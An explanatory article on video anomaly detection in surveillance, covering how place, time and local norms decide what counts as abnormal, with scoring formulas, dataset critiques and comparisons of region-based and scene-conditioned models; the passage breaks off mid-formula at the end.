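# Context-dependent alarms in video surveillance: how place, time and local norms decide what counts as abnormal

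## Why running is normal in one place and alarming in another

Video anomaly detection, used mainly in surveillance, automatically searches camera footage for events that depart from what is normal for their setting. People find it very hard to keep their attention on a screen where almost nothing happens, so the owners of camera networks use software to pick out the few moments that may deserve a look. Researchers call these moments anomalies, whether or not they involve danger, crime or bad intent.

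People run on a sports track all day, but hardly anyone runs in the lobby of a bank. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (Ramachandra, Jones and Vatsavai, 2020) defines an anomaly as either an unusual appearance or motion, or a usual one in an unusual location or at an unusual time. The second kind is a contextual anomaly, an event that is abnormal only given its context, meaning facts outside the movement itself such as the place, the position in the camera view, the hour, the day and the schedule of events. A runner makes much the same movement in the lobby as on the track, so a system that judges only the movement has to treat both runners alike and will be wrong about one of them.

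### From the camera to the operator

In a typical system, a detector, a program trained to recognise kinds of object, draws a box around each person or vehicle in a frame. A tracker links each person's boxes across frames, which gives a path and a speed. From these the system computes features, numbers that describe how the person looks and moves. It compares the features with a model of normality, its stored description of usual activity, and produces an anomaly score, which is higher the further the features are from normal. If the score passes a threshold that someone set beforehand, the system alerts an operator, who looks at the footage and decides whether to act.

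*A Background-Agnostic Framework with Adversarial Training for Abnormal Event Detection in Video* (Georgescu, Ionescu and colleagues, 2020) uses a fast detector that handles 72 frames a second on one graphics processor. The system crops each object out of the frame and computes optical flow, a map of how each point moved between neighbouring frames, so it doesn't need to follow an object for long. Three neural networks called auto-encoders, one for appearance and two for motion, are trained on normal footage to compress and rebuild these inputs. They make larger errors when rebuilding unfamiliar objects, and three classifiers use the errors to give each object an abnormality score.

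Because the networks focus on the object and ignore the background, the same trained system can be moved from one street to another, but Georgescu and colleagues state that this works only where the same events count as normal. A cropped picture of a runner doesn't show whether the person is in a gymnasium or a bank.

The score is a matter of degree, and only the threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Ramachandra and colleagues give the example of a tall man in a red shirt who walks along a pedestrian path at 1 metre per second. Nobody exactly like him may appear in the training footage, but he resembles many people who do, so his score should be low. If he moved at 10 metres per second, it should be much higher.

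### Scoring a runner

In the language of probability, an anomaly is an observation that is improbable given its context. Let x stand for what the camera records about a person and c for the context. Then p(x | c) is the probability of x among people observed in that context, and the anomaly score is

s = −ln p(x | c)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm changes the scale and not the order: a certain event scores 0, and every tenfold fall in probability adds about 2.3.

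Suppose that cameras have tracked 10,000 people in each of three places, and that x is simply "this person runs".

| Place | Runners among 10,000 people | Score given the place | Score from one pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports track | 6,000 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| Public square | 300 | 3.51 | 1.56 |
| Bank lobby | 2 | 8.52 | 1.56 |

With a threshold of 6, the only runners who trigger alarms are the two in the bank. On the track, a person who does not run scores 0.92, slightly more than a runner.

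The last column shows the results without context. In the pooled model, 6,302 of 30,000 people are runners, so p(x) is 0.21 and every runner scores 1.56, wherever they run. A threshold of 6 therefore misses the runners in the bank, and lowering it to 1.5 would catch them but also flag 6,300 runners on the track and in the square.

Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Context*, give the general form of this failure. The context-free probability is an average over contexts,

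p(x) = ∫ p(x | c) p(c) dc

in which each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs, p(c). An act that is very rare in one context vanishes into the average if it is common in another. Nor can anyone work backwards from the average. If 21 per cent of people ran in all three places, the bank included, the pooled figure would be the same.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue, without testing it experimentally, that making a model larger does not help it pick up the context while the training goal remains p(x), even though the bank lobby is visible in the picture. This needs a qualification, because if x includes the place, a model would give "running in the bank lobby" a probability of 2 in 30,000 and a score of 9.62, which is high enough to raise an alarm. But it would also give high scores to ordinary behaviour in any setting that the training footage seldom covers, because the setting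 itself is rare. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026) contains a proof that reducing a whole image to a single list of numbers is not enough when the right label depends on how a subject fits its surroundings, since two scenes that need opposite labels can end up with the same list. An example is children playing with a ball in a park or somewhere less suitable.

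The worked example is simpler than practice. Two runners are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate in the lobby could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in 10,000, which puts the score between 7.2 and 10.6. In a real system, x is a long list of features rather than a yes or no, and the score is often a distance or a reconstruction error used in place of −ln p(x | c). Somebody also has to choose the context c. During a fire drill everyone in the lobby may run, and a model whose only context is "bank lobby" will raise an alarm for each of them.

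The idea began outside surveillance and predates its use with deep networks. Early work on contextual anomalies dealt with time series and spatial data, according to *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), which credits a general method to Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*. That method separates environmental attributes from those that can indicate an anomaly. A user would never take an environmental attribute as a sign of an anomaly in itself, but it changes what to expect of the others. For a runner, the place and the hour are environmental and the speed is the indicator. Song and colleagues also had a practical motive, since people stop using software that reports too many unremarkable cases. They proposed three algorithms for learning the model and compared them with standard methods on more than 13 data sets. Later authors use "conditional anomaly" and "contextual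 anomaly" interchangeably, and *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) names time and space as the usual contextual features.

### Types of anomaly

Ramachandra and colleagues list five common types of anomaly and treat a sixth, location-dependent anomalies, separately. The types differ in how much footage a system needs to find them.

| Type | Example | What the system has to examine |
|---|---|---|
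| Appearance | A large boulder on a road | Part of a single frame |
| Short-term motion | A person running in a library | Part of the view over a short time |
| Long-term trajectory | Zigzag walking; loitering near an embassy | A longer stretch of footage |
| Group | People walking in formation, like a marching band | Two or more parts of the view together |
| Location-dependent | Walking on grass that is off limits | The position within this camera's view |
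| Time-of-day | People entering a cinema at dawn | The hour, usually with a separate model of normality for each period |

The types overlap. The person in the library is listed under motion, but the motion is odd only because the place is a library. A general description of the surroundings may not be enough to identify a location-dependent anomaly. If people cross one lawn in the view every day but never cross the lawn beside it, "a person on grass" describes both cases, and only the position distinguishes them. Ramachandra and colleagues found that the public test collections of the time contained mainly appearance and short-term motion anomalies, so a good result on those collections was weak evidence of performance on the other types in the table.

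### Absolute and conditional events

*CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 2,950 YouTube videos, distinguishes 18 absolute events from 14 conditional ones. Absolute events, such as vandalism or falling down, count as abnormal everywhere. Conditional events are normal or abnormal depending on the circumstances, and by this definition running is conditional. Crossing a road is normal on a zebra crossing with a green light but abnormal for a jaywalker, and climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear but abnormal without it. The labels combine an event, a scene and an attribute such as "green light". Of the 1,443 combinations, 603 involve conditional events, and 194 of those are normal.

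An absolute event, one that is abnormal everywhere, has a low probability p(x | c) in every context c. Its pooled probability p(x) is therefore low too, so a simpler model that ignores context is enough to detect it. Wilkinghoff and colleagues prefer the simpler model in such cases.

Whether an event counts as abnormal everywhere depends on which places one has considered. Yu and colleagues class a brawl as an absolute anomaly, but *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its argument with a boxing match, where a fight is normal in the ring but an anomaly in the audience. *Human-Centric Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos Using YOLO-World and Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning* (2025) calls shooting a "globally abnormal event" but adds that it might be routine in a gun club, and *CueBench* lists it as conditional. The absolute list also includes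 queue-jumping, so "absolute" doesn't mean serious. For a particular installation, it is more useful to define "absolute" as abnormal in every place where its cameras are installed.

### Rare, dangerous, forbidden, suspicious

An operator may take an alarm to mean that an event is rare, dangerous or forbidden, or that somebody looks suspicious. The score −ln p(x | c) measures only how rare x is in context c.

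A marching band on an ordinary street is rare and will score high, though it threatens nobody and may well have a permit. Conversely, if a dealer sells drugs on the same corner every afternoon, a model trained on footage of that corner will treat the illegal sales as part of the normal day. For a person asleep on a bench, the four meanings of "abnormal" can give different answers. The sight may be common in one park and unheard of in another. The sleeper may be in danger if the night is cold or the cause is illness. Some towns forbid sleeping on benches, and whether the sleeper looks suspicious depends largely on who is watching.

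Research data also include events that are rare but not concerning. In a widely used set of recordings from pedestrian walkways at the University of California, San Diego, everything other than a pedestrian counts as an anomaly, and Ramachandra and colleagues list "wheelchair" among the labels. A wheelchair on that path was unusual only in the statistical sense. A system that treats rarity as a reason for suspicion will therefore burden some groups of people more than others.

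Newer systems often use a vision-language model, which is trained on text together with images or video, to judge a clip, and the written instructions can mix different meanings of "abnormal". In *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, Song and Lee (2026) use a single yes-or-no question about whether a clip is "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous". This matters little for their study, which compares ways of scoring the same answer, but an operator could not tell which of the five words a "yes" referred to. The instructions in *TAU-Bench* (2026) list running where people expect calm alongside fire, trespassing and theft-like interactions, and they don't accept ambiguity alone as a reason to answer "Normal". *QVAD* (2026) uses a question about criminal activity in one setting. For another data set, its system looks for departures from normal interaction and does not count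 ambiguous activity or people running normally as anomalies. An ambiguous case of running could therefore trigger an alarm under one of these sets of instructions but not another.

### Three families of system

The oldest approach is the fixed rule, which raises an alarm whenever a written condition holds, for example "a person inside this marked area after 22:00". Rules suit things that are forbidden, and an operator can see at once why an alarm was raised, but they cover only the situations their author foresaw.

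A classifier of named actions learns from labelled examples, such as fighting, burglary or arson, and reports new footage that resembles them. This method suits absolute events. Georgescu and colleagues regard it as action recognition rather than anomaly detection in the usual sense, because the label does not depend on the context. A classifier trained to recognise running will report it both on a track and in a bank, unless someone adds a rule about the place.

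The third family learns a model of normality from footage of ordinary activity and flags whatever departs from it. Such a model can give the three runners three different scores if it models each place separately, but many don't. Mumcu and colleagues examined 46 papers on video anomaly detection from five leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. None modeled what is normal at each location in a view, and 16 relied on a language model's built-in definition of normal instead of learning it only from the training footage.

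One general model can serve many cameras without retraining, and it finds common events such as fights and falls. Mumcu and colleagues grant this, but their comparison suggests how much performance can suffer without training on the scene. Three systems that use pretrained models without such training had scored 0.80 to 0.85 on a collection of crime videos, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.49 to 0.56 on footage of a single street, where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Two methods that had learned from that street, one of them developed by Mumcu and colleagues, reached 0.67, which is still far from reliable.

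A system that learns what is normal from the scene can miss rule-breaking that happens there often, such as dealing on the corner. The more regularly people break a rule in front of the camera, the lower the anomaly score for breaking it, until only a written rule or a classifier trained on that act will raise an alarm.

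## Choosing what should raise an alarm and recording normal activity

Before a system can score footage, its owner has to decide what should raise an alarm. The owner can choose named events such as fighting, write rules for the site, or have the system learn from recordings what is usual there. *A Day on Campus* (Mantini, Li and Shah, 2020) points out that an owner who knows exactly which events matter doesn't need a model of normality, because the system only has to recognise those events. But the events that matter vary with the camera's position and surroundings, and owners rarely know all of them in advance.

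### Named events, site rules and learned normality

A list of named events is the easiest option to inspect. Buyers can test the software on each event, operators know what an alarm refers to, and lawmakers can permit detection of some events and not others, as France did for the 2024 Olympics. But the system misses anything the list leaves out. *Beyond Isolated Entities* (Pan, Cheng and Yang, 2026), a paper on detection for patrol robots, argues that real sites produce too many kinds of rare event for anyone to list before deployment.

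Site rules can include facts that no general list contains, such as which gate the night staff use or which lawn is closed. But somebody has to write these rules for every camera and update them when the site changes. If nobody updates them, the system keeps applying the old rules without any sign of a fault.

A system that learns what is normal can flag events nobody thought of, but its owner can't say beforehand exactly what will trigger an alarm. This is a problem where the law requires a list of triggers.

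### Loitering under each approach

Buyers need to see how a system defines each event as well as the event's name, because programmers have defined "loitering", for example, in incompatible ways. *Video Event Recognition for Surveillance Applications (VERSA)* (2010) defines it as staying in an area marked by the user for longer than a set time. *I-SAFE* (2019) defines it as moving back and forth around a central spot. *TriNetra* (2026) defines it as hardly moving for at least 150 frames, which is six seconds at 25 frames a second, and has a separate flag for pacing. Someone who stands still to read a phone message could therefore be loitering under *TriNetra*'s definition but not *I-SAFE*'s, while someone who paces outside a door for ten minutes could be loitering only under *I-SAFE*'s.

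The simplest definition is a dwell time, such as "in view for more than ten minutes", which anyone can understand and check. But if the camera overlooks a bus stop where buses come every 15 minutes, people waiting for the bus will set off alarms all day.

A site rule can exempt a bus stop from loitering alarms. *Composite Event Recognition for Maritime Monitoring* (2019) has a similar rule for ships, which counts a vessel as loitering if it stops or moves slowly for more than 30 minutes, unless it is at anchor or near a port or the coast, where waiting is normal. But an exemption would also let someone planning a robbery watch a shop from the bus shelter for an hour without raising an alarm, and if the bus company moves the stop, the rule will exempt the wrong place. A longer time limit for the shelter, say 40 minutes, would leave a smaller gap than a full exemption.

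The third option is to measure how long people usually stay and flag unusually long stays. Fereydouni, Ebong and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Responsible AI-Assisted Video Solutions*, measured dwell times in the seating area of a public market in a US city, to help its managers rather than to raise alarms. On 2 May 2025, they counted 138 stays of at least a minute. Half were shorter than about 3.6 minutes, but some people sat for more than half an hour, which raised the mean to about 22 minutes. A ten-minute rule would have flagged all of these long stays.

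With data this lopsided, the alarm threshold depends heavily on which statistic and which day are used to set it. A common rule of thumb is to raise an alarm when a stay exceeds the mean by two standard deviations. By the market's figures, that threshold would be 55 minutes using data from 3 May and 97 minutes using data from 4 May, although both days fell within the same festival. A percentile suits such data better. Flagging the longest 1 per cent of the 1,221 stays recorded over 17 days would have produced about 12 alarms. But a percentile threshold set this way would flag some stays even if all of them were harmless.

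Fereydouni and colleagues capped stays at two hours because the system restarted periodically and gave people new identity numbers. A tracker can also split one long stay into several short ones if it loses a seated person and then detects them again as someone new. Any loitering alarm that times individuals has this weakness, whether its time limit comes from a rule or from data.

Some learned systems don't measure duration. In *Street Scene*, Ramachandra and Jones (2019) tested a method that examines 4 or 7 frames at a time, less than half a second of footage. The version based on motion could not detect loiterers because they had stopped moving. A version that compares each frame with a stored background could detect them only briefly, because a motionless person became part of that background within a few frames. A sensible way to detect loitering is therefore to use a written rule, with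 the number of minutes based on dwell times measured at the site.

### How many days to record

A system that learns what is normal needs reference footage, which should come from the same camera the system will monitor. Ramachandra and Jones explain that a system can learn that part of a view is off limits only from footage of that view in which nobody walks there. Footage from different cameras can also give conflicting examples of normal activity. A truck backing up to a building is normal at a loading dock but may be abnormal elsewhere, so Ramachandra and colleagues require the same activities to be normal in all the scenes used for one model.

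No fixed number of days of recording suits every site. Yang and Radke (2024), in *Context-aware Video Anomaly Detection in Long-Term Datasets*, observe that researchers usually test on videos a few minutes long, while security cameras record the same scene for months or years. The longer datasets they compare cover a week, eight months and a year, though the year-long one includes only the same half-hour of each day. Their own dataset covers more than three months at a baseball stadium, where a crowd at 11:30 a.m. is ordinary on a game day but unexpected on other days.

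A rough calculation helps to choose the length. If an activity happens on average once every D days, at random and independently, the chance that T days of footage contain no example of it is

P(none) = e^(−T/D)

Suppose a wheelchair user passes the camera about once a week. A week of footage then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no wheelchair user, and three weeks have a 5 per cent chance. As a rule of thumb, the recording should last at least three times as long as the usual gap between occurrences of the rarest harmless activity the system must recognise. Even then, it may contain only a single example, which may be too little to learn from. For activities that happen only on match days, only those days count towards the recording time, and three months may contain just a few. In a longer recording, however, the oldest footage may no longer match current habits.

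The recording also has to cover changes in how the scene looks on camera. Mantini and colleagues filmed one university walkway for 24 hours, and their camera switched to infrared after dark, which changed the whole image. Ramachandra and Jones filmed their street only in daytime, over two summers. A system trained on that footage would have no basis for judging the same street on a winter night.

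### Unwanted conduct in the footage

Rule-breaking in the reference footage, such as the drug dealing on the street corner, impairs some types of model more than others. Ramachandra and Jones's method stores examples of what happened in each small region of the view and scores new footage by its distance from the nearest example. A single jaywalker in the reference footage could therefore make similar crossings at that spot look normal. In a model that scores events by how often they occur, one jaywalker among thousands of pedestrians would hardly change the score.

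Ramachandra and Jones dealt with the problem by selecting training clips that met written conditions. Pedestrians had to be walking, jogging or pushing a stroller in one direction on the pavement, getting in or out of a car, or standing at a parking meter. Cars had to be parked or driven legally, and cyclists had to keep to the bike lane except when turning. The training clips therefore contain no jaywalkers, while about 2.7 hours of test footage contain 61. The system learns to flag jaywalking because the researchers left it out, even if it was common on the street. Their selection of clips built a site rule into the learned model of normality.

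The conditions also excluded harmless behaviour. The abnormal events in the test clips include two people sitting on a bench, six pedestrians who turned round and walked back, eight cases of workers in the bushes and a parking officer writing a ticket. Anyone who cleans reference footage for a real site should check whether they are also removing harmless behaviour.

Inconsistent cleaning can also make the same kind of event count as normal in the training clips and abnormal in the test clips. *Anomaly Detection in Video Sequence with Appearance-Motion Correspondence* (2019) reports this for some events in UCSD Ped1, an early dataset. A system can't learn such a distinction from examples, and adjusting the threshold won't correct it.

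### Harmless conduct that is missing or rare

Recording for longer helps when harmless conduct is missing from the footage by chance, but not when the conduct is rare. Mantini and colleagues counted 721 less common events in their 24 hours of footage and estimated that 31,675 people walked past. The formula s = −ln p from the previous section turns these counts into scores.

| Event in 24 hours | Count | Score |
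|---|---|---|
| Walking | 31,675 | 0.02 |
| Riding a bicycle | 196 | 5.11 |
| Riding a mobility scooter | 9 | 8.19 |
| Running | 8 | 8.31 |
| Leaving a bag behind | 2 | 9.69 |
| Walking with balloons | 2 | 9.69 |

An abandoned bag and a bunch of balloons get the same score. With a threshold of 6, a system that recognised every event perfectly would send 282 alarms in the day, including two for bags and nine for people on mobility scooters. The scores would be much the same with a month of footage, because the proportions would hardly change.

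If a model counts how often activities occur, the owner can list harmless activities that should never raise an alarm. A model that stores examples may need only a few recordings of a mobility scooter in each part of the view to accept scooters as normal, just as a single recording of a jaywalker can lead it to accept jaywalking. The owner could ask volunteers to supply the scooter recordings.

### Datasets that settle "normal" in advance

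Most researchers download a public dataset rather than choose reference footage for a site. Someone else has already decided what is normal in that dataset. The table shows five datasets that recur in the research.

| Dataset | Camera views | Training and test videos | Events labelled abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Ped2 (2010) | 1 | 16 and 12 | Bicycles, skateboards, carts |
| CUHK Avenue (2013) | 1 | 16 and 21 | 47 events, including running and throwing objects |
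| ShanghaiTech (2017) | 13 | 330 and 107 | 130 events, including cycling, chasing and fighting |
| Street Scene (2019) | 1 | 46 and 35 | 205 events of 17 types |
| NWPU Campus (2023) | 43 | 305 and 242 | 28 classes |

The three oldest datasets come from university campuses and treat walking as the normal activity. *Multi-Task Learning based Video Anomaly Detection with Attention* (2022) reports that Ped2 and ShanghaiTech both count people walking on the pavement as normal and bicycles, cars, running and chasing as abnormal. *Spatio-temporal Video Parsing for Abnormality Detection* (2015) notes that the events in Ped2 were not staged. The cyclists were therefore ordinary people crossing the campus. Ramachandra and Jones add that a system can find all the anomalies in the UCSD footage from single frames. A high score on Ped2 thus shows that a system detects things other than pedestrians on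 a walkway, but not whether it could learn that cycling is normal on the next street.

ShanghaiTech has more camera views, but the definition of normal doesn't change between them. ShanghaiTech University explains on its page *ShanghaiTech Campus dataset (Anomaly Detection)* that a trained model should ideally work directly in many scenes, and the dataset serves that aim. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) object in *A New Comprehensive Benchmark for Semi-supervised Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* that the bicycles, cars and strollers labelled abnormal in ShanghaiTech seem normal in real life. *Advancing Video Anomaly Detection* (2024) likewise calls some anomaly types in the early datasets "questionable".

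Street Scene differed from earlier datasets because many of its labels depend on position. For example, a cyclist is normal in the bike lane but abnormal a few metres away. The dataset shows a single two-lane street with bike lanes and pavements, and none of its 205 events were staged. The most frequent types are jaywalking (61), cyclists outside the bike lane (42) and loitering (36). The training clips total only about an hour, which is far too short to represent how a street changes over a week.

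Cao and colleagues built NWPU Campus to include scene-dependent anomalies, which are events that are normal in one camera view and abnormal in another. For example, a car turning left is abnormal only at junctions where a sign forbids it. Their general example is football, which is normal on a playground and abnormal on a road. The dataset contains 16 hours of video. Twelve of those hours are for training, an average of about 17 minutes per view.

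*NWPU Campus dataset*, the official web page by Cao, Lu and colleagues, lists only four of the 28 event classes as scene-dependent: cycling on a footpath, wrong turns, trucks, and taking photographs in a restricted area. The labels only classify frames as normal or abnormal, without naming the event, so an overall score can't show how well a system handles those four classes.

The same researchers also rearranged part of ShanghaiTech to isolate the effect of context. They moved clips of cyclists in one view from the test set into the training set and left cycling out of the training clips for three other views. This choice of training clips made cycling normal in the first view and abnormal in the other three.

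Several of the older datasets are still in use. *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation* (October 2026) reports tests on Avenue, ShanghaiTech and NWPU Campus, and *Video Anomaly Detection with Structured Keywords* (2025) still used Ped2, on which systems had reached 99 per cent by 2019. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues tested on Avenue, ShanghaiTech and part of NWPU Campus. Their system detects unusual relations between people and objects, so they kept only anomalies that don't depend on the scene, such as climbing, stealing and fighting. That left 64 of the 124 abnormal test videos. Buyers who see "NWPU Campus" in a supplier's results should ask whether the tests included the videos in which context matters.

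### What acted events can show

Anomalies are rare, so Cao and colleagues had more than 30 volunteers perform many of the events in NWPU Campus. Most of the anomalies in Avenue are also staged. Staging lets researchers test for thefts and fights that might not occur in months of filming, and they know exactly what happened and when.

If the same few people perform all the crimes, a system may learn to recognise the performers. As a control, Cao and colleagues therefore had volunteers perform harmless versions where possible, such as walking up to a fence and leaving instead of climbing it. A system that raises an alarm for both versions has not learned to distinguish climbing a fence from standing near one.

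Acted events can't show how often an alarm will be right in daily use. Abnormal frames make up 17 per cent of the NWPU Campus test footage because the researchers staged them, whereas a real camera may record no theft all year. Acted events may also look different from real events. The volunteers took careful precautions in most of the abnormal scenes, so an acted fall may look gentler than an accidental one, and an actor playing a thief has no reason to hide from the camera. Good results on staged events are a reason to try a system at a site, but an estimate of its false alarms has to come from ordinary footage recorded there.

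## Scoring by place: camera view, region and scene type

An anomaly score can depend on where an event appears in a camera's view, which camera recorded it, or the type of scene, such as a street or a beach. In the formula s = −ln p(x | c), the context c is then an image patch, a camera number or a scene type. Finer divisions let the score reflect more differences between places but leave less footage for each one.

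### Why autoencoders miss position

Many detectors use a convolutional autoencoder, which learns to rebuild normal frames and flags whatever it rebuilds badly. The network examines a frame with small filters that slide across the whole picture. If x is the picture and w the weights of a filter, its output at position u is

y(u) = Σₖ wₖ x(u + k)

The network uses the same weights at every position u in the picture. When a shape moves, the output and the error move with it and are otherwise unchanged. A network that can rebuild a cyclist in the bike lane can therefore rebuild the same cyclist on the pavement.

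*Detecting Contextual Anomalies by Discovering Consistent Spatial Regions* (Yang and Radke, 2025) uses a toy test to show that an autoencoder can miss objects that are in the wrong place. In the training pictures, red squares appeared only in the upper left quarter and blue circles only in the bottom half. Half of the test pictures followed the same rule, and the other half had squares and circles anywhere. The autoencoder reconstructed every test picture perfectly, so its errors were no higher when a shape was out of place.

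The test doesn't rule out every autoencoder, because filters behave differently at the edge of a picture and a designer can supply the coordinates as an extra input. But the same weakness shows up on Street Scene's real footage. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Mumcu, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports scores there for an autoencoder from 2016. On a scale of 0 to 100, the autoencoder scored 61.0 for ranking abnormal frames above normal ones, where 50 is chance, but only 0.3 for marking the right part of the frame.

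### Learning regions from what moves through them

An obvious way to account for place is to divide the camera view into rectangles and model each one separately. Ramachandra and Jones did this in the original Street Scene study, with 2,304 regions. Yang and Radke object that a typical camera view doesn't have hundreds of patterns of normal activity, and that small rectangles contain too few objects to learn from. When they tried squares of 40 by 40 pixels, many had no examples. Their method instead groups pixels where similar things happen.

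To find objects, the system starts with a pretrained detector, which misses many of them on Street Scene because the camera looks down from above, the light varies and objects block one another. The system therefore adds anything that stands out from a learned background, then discards patches that look too much like that background. It assigns each remaining object to one of four classes (person, bicycle, car or motorcycle) and measures its main direction and speed from optical flow. A tracker links the object's boxes over three frames. Each object enters the model of normality as six numbers, four for the class and two for the motion.

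Next, the system builds a heat map, a running tally for every pixel of which classes, directions and speeds have occurred there. For an object centred at (a, b), it adds

G(x, y) = exp(−[(x − a)² + (y − b)²] / 2σ²)

to the tally of each pixel (x, y) inside the object's box. The pixel at the centre gains 1 and pixels further out gain less, at a rate set by σ. By the end of the training footage, a pixel in the bike lane has a high tally for bicycles going one way, and a pixel in a traffic lane has a high tally for fast cars.

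The system then sorts the pixels into K clusters with a Gaussian mixture, a model that describes data as a sum of bell-shaped clusters:

p(f) = Σᵢ πᵢ N(f; μᵢ, Σᵢ)

Here f is the list of tallies for a pixel. Each cluster i has a weight πᵢ, a centre μᵢ and a covariance matrix Σᵢ, which describes the cluster's spread and how the tallies vary together. Each cluster of pixels becomes a region, such as a traffic lane or a pavement.

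For each region, the system fits another Gaussian mixture, this time to the six-number descriptions of the objects seen there. Its clusters correspond to typical activities, such as cars driving along the lane at the usual speed. The number of clusters can differ between regions, up to 20, and is chosen by a standard criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clusters.

To score a new object, the system finds the region r that contains the starting point of its track and computes

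s = −ln p(f | r)

where f is now the object's description. This is the same score as for the runner in the bank lobby, with a region of the picture as the context. The score of a frame is the highest score of any object in it.

To choose K, the number of regions, Yang and Radke tried values from 2 to 16 and measured how much the models of normality differed between regions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The average difference on Street Scene peaked at 14.75 with 12 regions. It was only 4.99 for a grid of 144 squares, because many squares held much the same activity. The calculation needs only normal footage, so an owner can choose K without any examples of anomalies.

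### A jaywalker's score, step by step

In one Street Scene test clip, a person gets out of a car, steps into the bike lane and walks across the traffic lanes. Yang and Radke plotted the person's anomaly score throughout. It stays low in the parking area and the bike lane, which fits the training footage of people getting in and out of cars, and jumps as soon as the person enters a traffic lane. A threshold between the two levels would trigger an alarm only at that point.

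The regions also help explain an alarm. An operator can see which region the person was in and look up the training examples closest to the centre of each of that region's clusters, which show what usually happens there.

The short description has only four classes, so the system has to treat a mobility scooter as a person, a bicycle, a car or a motorcycle, and the choice may decide whether its rider triggers an alarm on the pavement. Yang and Radke's examples of successful detections include a dog on the pavement and a parking attendant ticketing a car. Both are anomalies by the dataset's labels, but many camera owners would count them as nuisance alarms.

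### Results on Street Scene

The table compares ways of handling position on Street Scene. The region score measures whether a method marks the right part of a frame, the track score measures whether it finds an abnormal person or vehicle along its path, and frame-level AUC measures only how well it identifies which frames contain an anomaly. T-EVAL, a method from 2024, stores short tracks from normal footage with their location, size, class and path, and compares each new track with stored ones from the same part of the view.

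| Method | How it handles position | Region score | Track score | Frame-level AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Not at all | 0.3 | 2.0 | 61.0 |
| Ramachandra and Jones, comparison with a background | 2,304 rectangles | 21.0 | 53.0 | 61.0 |
| Yang and Radke, grid | 144 squares | 25.9 | 56.1 | 70.2 |
| Yang and Radke, regions | 12 regions | 34.0 | 62.5 | 67.0 |
| T-EVAL | Location stored with each track | 30.9 | 72.9 | 66.0 |
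| T-EVAL with text descriptions | Location stored with each track | 31.1 | 73.5 | 66.8 |

The 12 regions are best at marking the right place, T-EVAL is better at catching abnormal tracks, and the grid has the highest frame-level AUC. The grid used the same six numbers per object as the 12 regions, so the differences between their scores come from how the view was divided. The grid's lead on frames is less useful to an operator who needs to know where to look, because a system can do moderately well on frames while marking almost nothing correctly within them, as the autoencoder did.

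Yang and Radke partly attribute their lower track score to the short time window. Three frames are too few to recognise behaviour such as soliciting, which only becomes apparent over a longer path.

The result also depends heavily on the number of regions. The region score falls to 28.9 with 10 regions and to 29.9 with 16. Either change would put the method behind T-EVAL, so a buyer should ask how a supplier chose the number. Removing speed raises the region score to 35.6 and the AUC to 73.1 but lowers the track score to 56.7, so the figures only partly support Yang and Radke's conclusion that the best performance needs all three attributes (class, direction and speed). Leaving out speed would still make little sense for a camera where speeding matters.

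Dividing the view helps less where anomalies don't depend on position. On ShanghaiTech, where the method needs a separate map for each of the 13 views, it reached a region score of 46.8, compared with 59.6 for T-EVAL. Many anomalies in that dataset, such as fighting, depend on what people do with their bodies, and the six numbers don't describe posture. Yang and Radke suggest adding posture information.

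### One model for many cameras

Owners of large camera networks may not want a separate model for every camera. *CRCL* (2025) describes training separately for each scene as computationally demanding and impractical, but also criticises the usual alternative of pooling the footage and ignoring the differences between scenes. A scene-conditioned model is a compromise in which all cameras share one model, which receives an extra input that identifies or describes the scene.

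*Hierarchical Semantic Contrast for Scene-aware Video Anomaly Detection* (Sun and Gong, 2023) is an early example. It treats an activity as an anomaly in a scene if normal footage of that scene never shows it. A pretrained network labels the background while masking out people and vehicles, and a clustering program sorts the results into scene classes. An encoder then combines each object's features with the scene's features into one code. During training, the system pulls together the codes of objects from the same scene class and pushes apart those from different classes. Within each scene, it does the same for types of object and action.

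At test time, the system rebuilds a new object's features from a weighted mix of stored normal codes, giving the most similar codes the most weight. If the normal footage of a scene contains no cyclists, a cyclist there should have no close match among the codes, and the reconstruction error will be large. The system rebuilds only the object, so irrelevant background details don't add to the error.

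Sun and Gong tested this on three pairs of ShanghaiTech views. For the first pair, they moved some clips of cyclists into the training footage, which made cycling normal in one view but left it abnormal in the other. Their system reached AUCs of 86.9, 82.6 and 91.0 on the three pairs. The best results among four earlier methods were 78.4, 75.2 and 66.8.

The scene input explains only part of that lead. In a simplified version of the system, adding it raised the AUC from 78.6 to 81.0 on the first pair and from 76.4 to 78.2 on the second. On the original ShanghaiTech dataset, where context hardly matters, it lowered the AUC only slightly, from 80.8 to 80.7.

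Another part of the lead came from artificial examples. Separating the data by scene leaves even fewer examples of harmless but uncommon actions in each scene. Sun and Gong made additional examples by rotating the joints of tracked skeletons and dropping frames, which raised the AUC on the first pair from 82.8 to 86.9. This method can only vary actions that the camera has already recorded.

Cao and colleagues tested scene input more directly with the model they published alongside NWPU Campus. The model predicts the next frame of a crop around each object and also receives a picture of the background with the objects masked out. Adding the background input raised the AUC from 65.8 to 68.2 on NWPU Campus, and from 70.4 to 82.7 on a part of ShanghaiTech that they had rearranged so that whether cycling was abnormal depended on the scene. The smaller gain on NWPU Campus is unsurprising, because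 few of its event classes depend on the scene.

### A camera number in a denoising model

Uni-DSM, the system presented in *A Unified Score Matching Paradigm for Video Anomaly Detection and Anticipation*, uses the camera number as its scene input. It cuts a crop of 160 by 160 pixels around each tracked object and examines eight frames at a time. During training, the system adds random noise to normal crops, and the network learns to estimate the direction back to the clean version. For a clean clip x and a noisy version x̃, with noise of size σ, that target is

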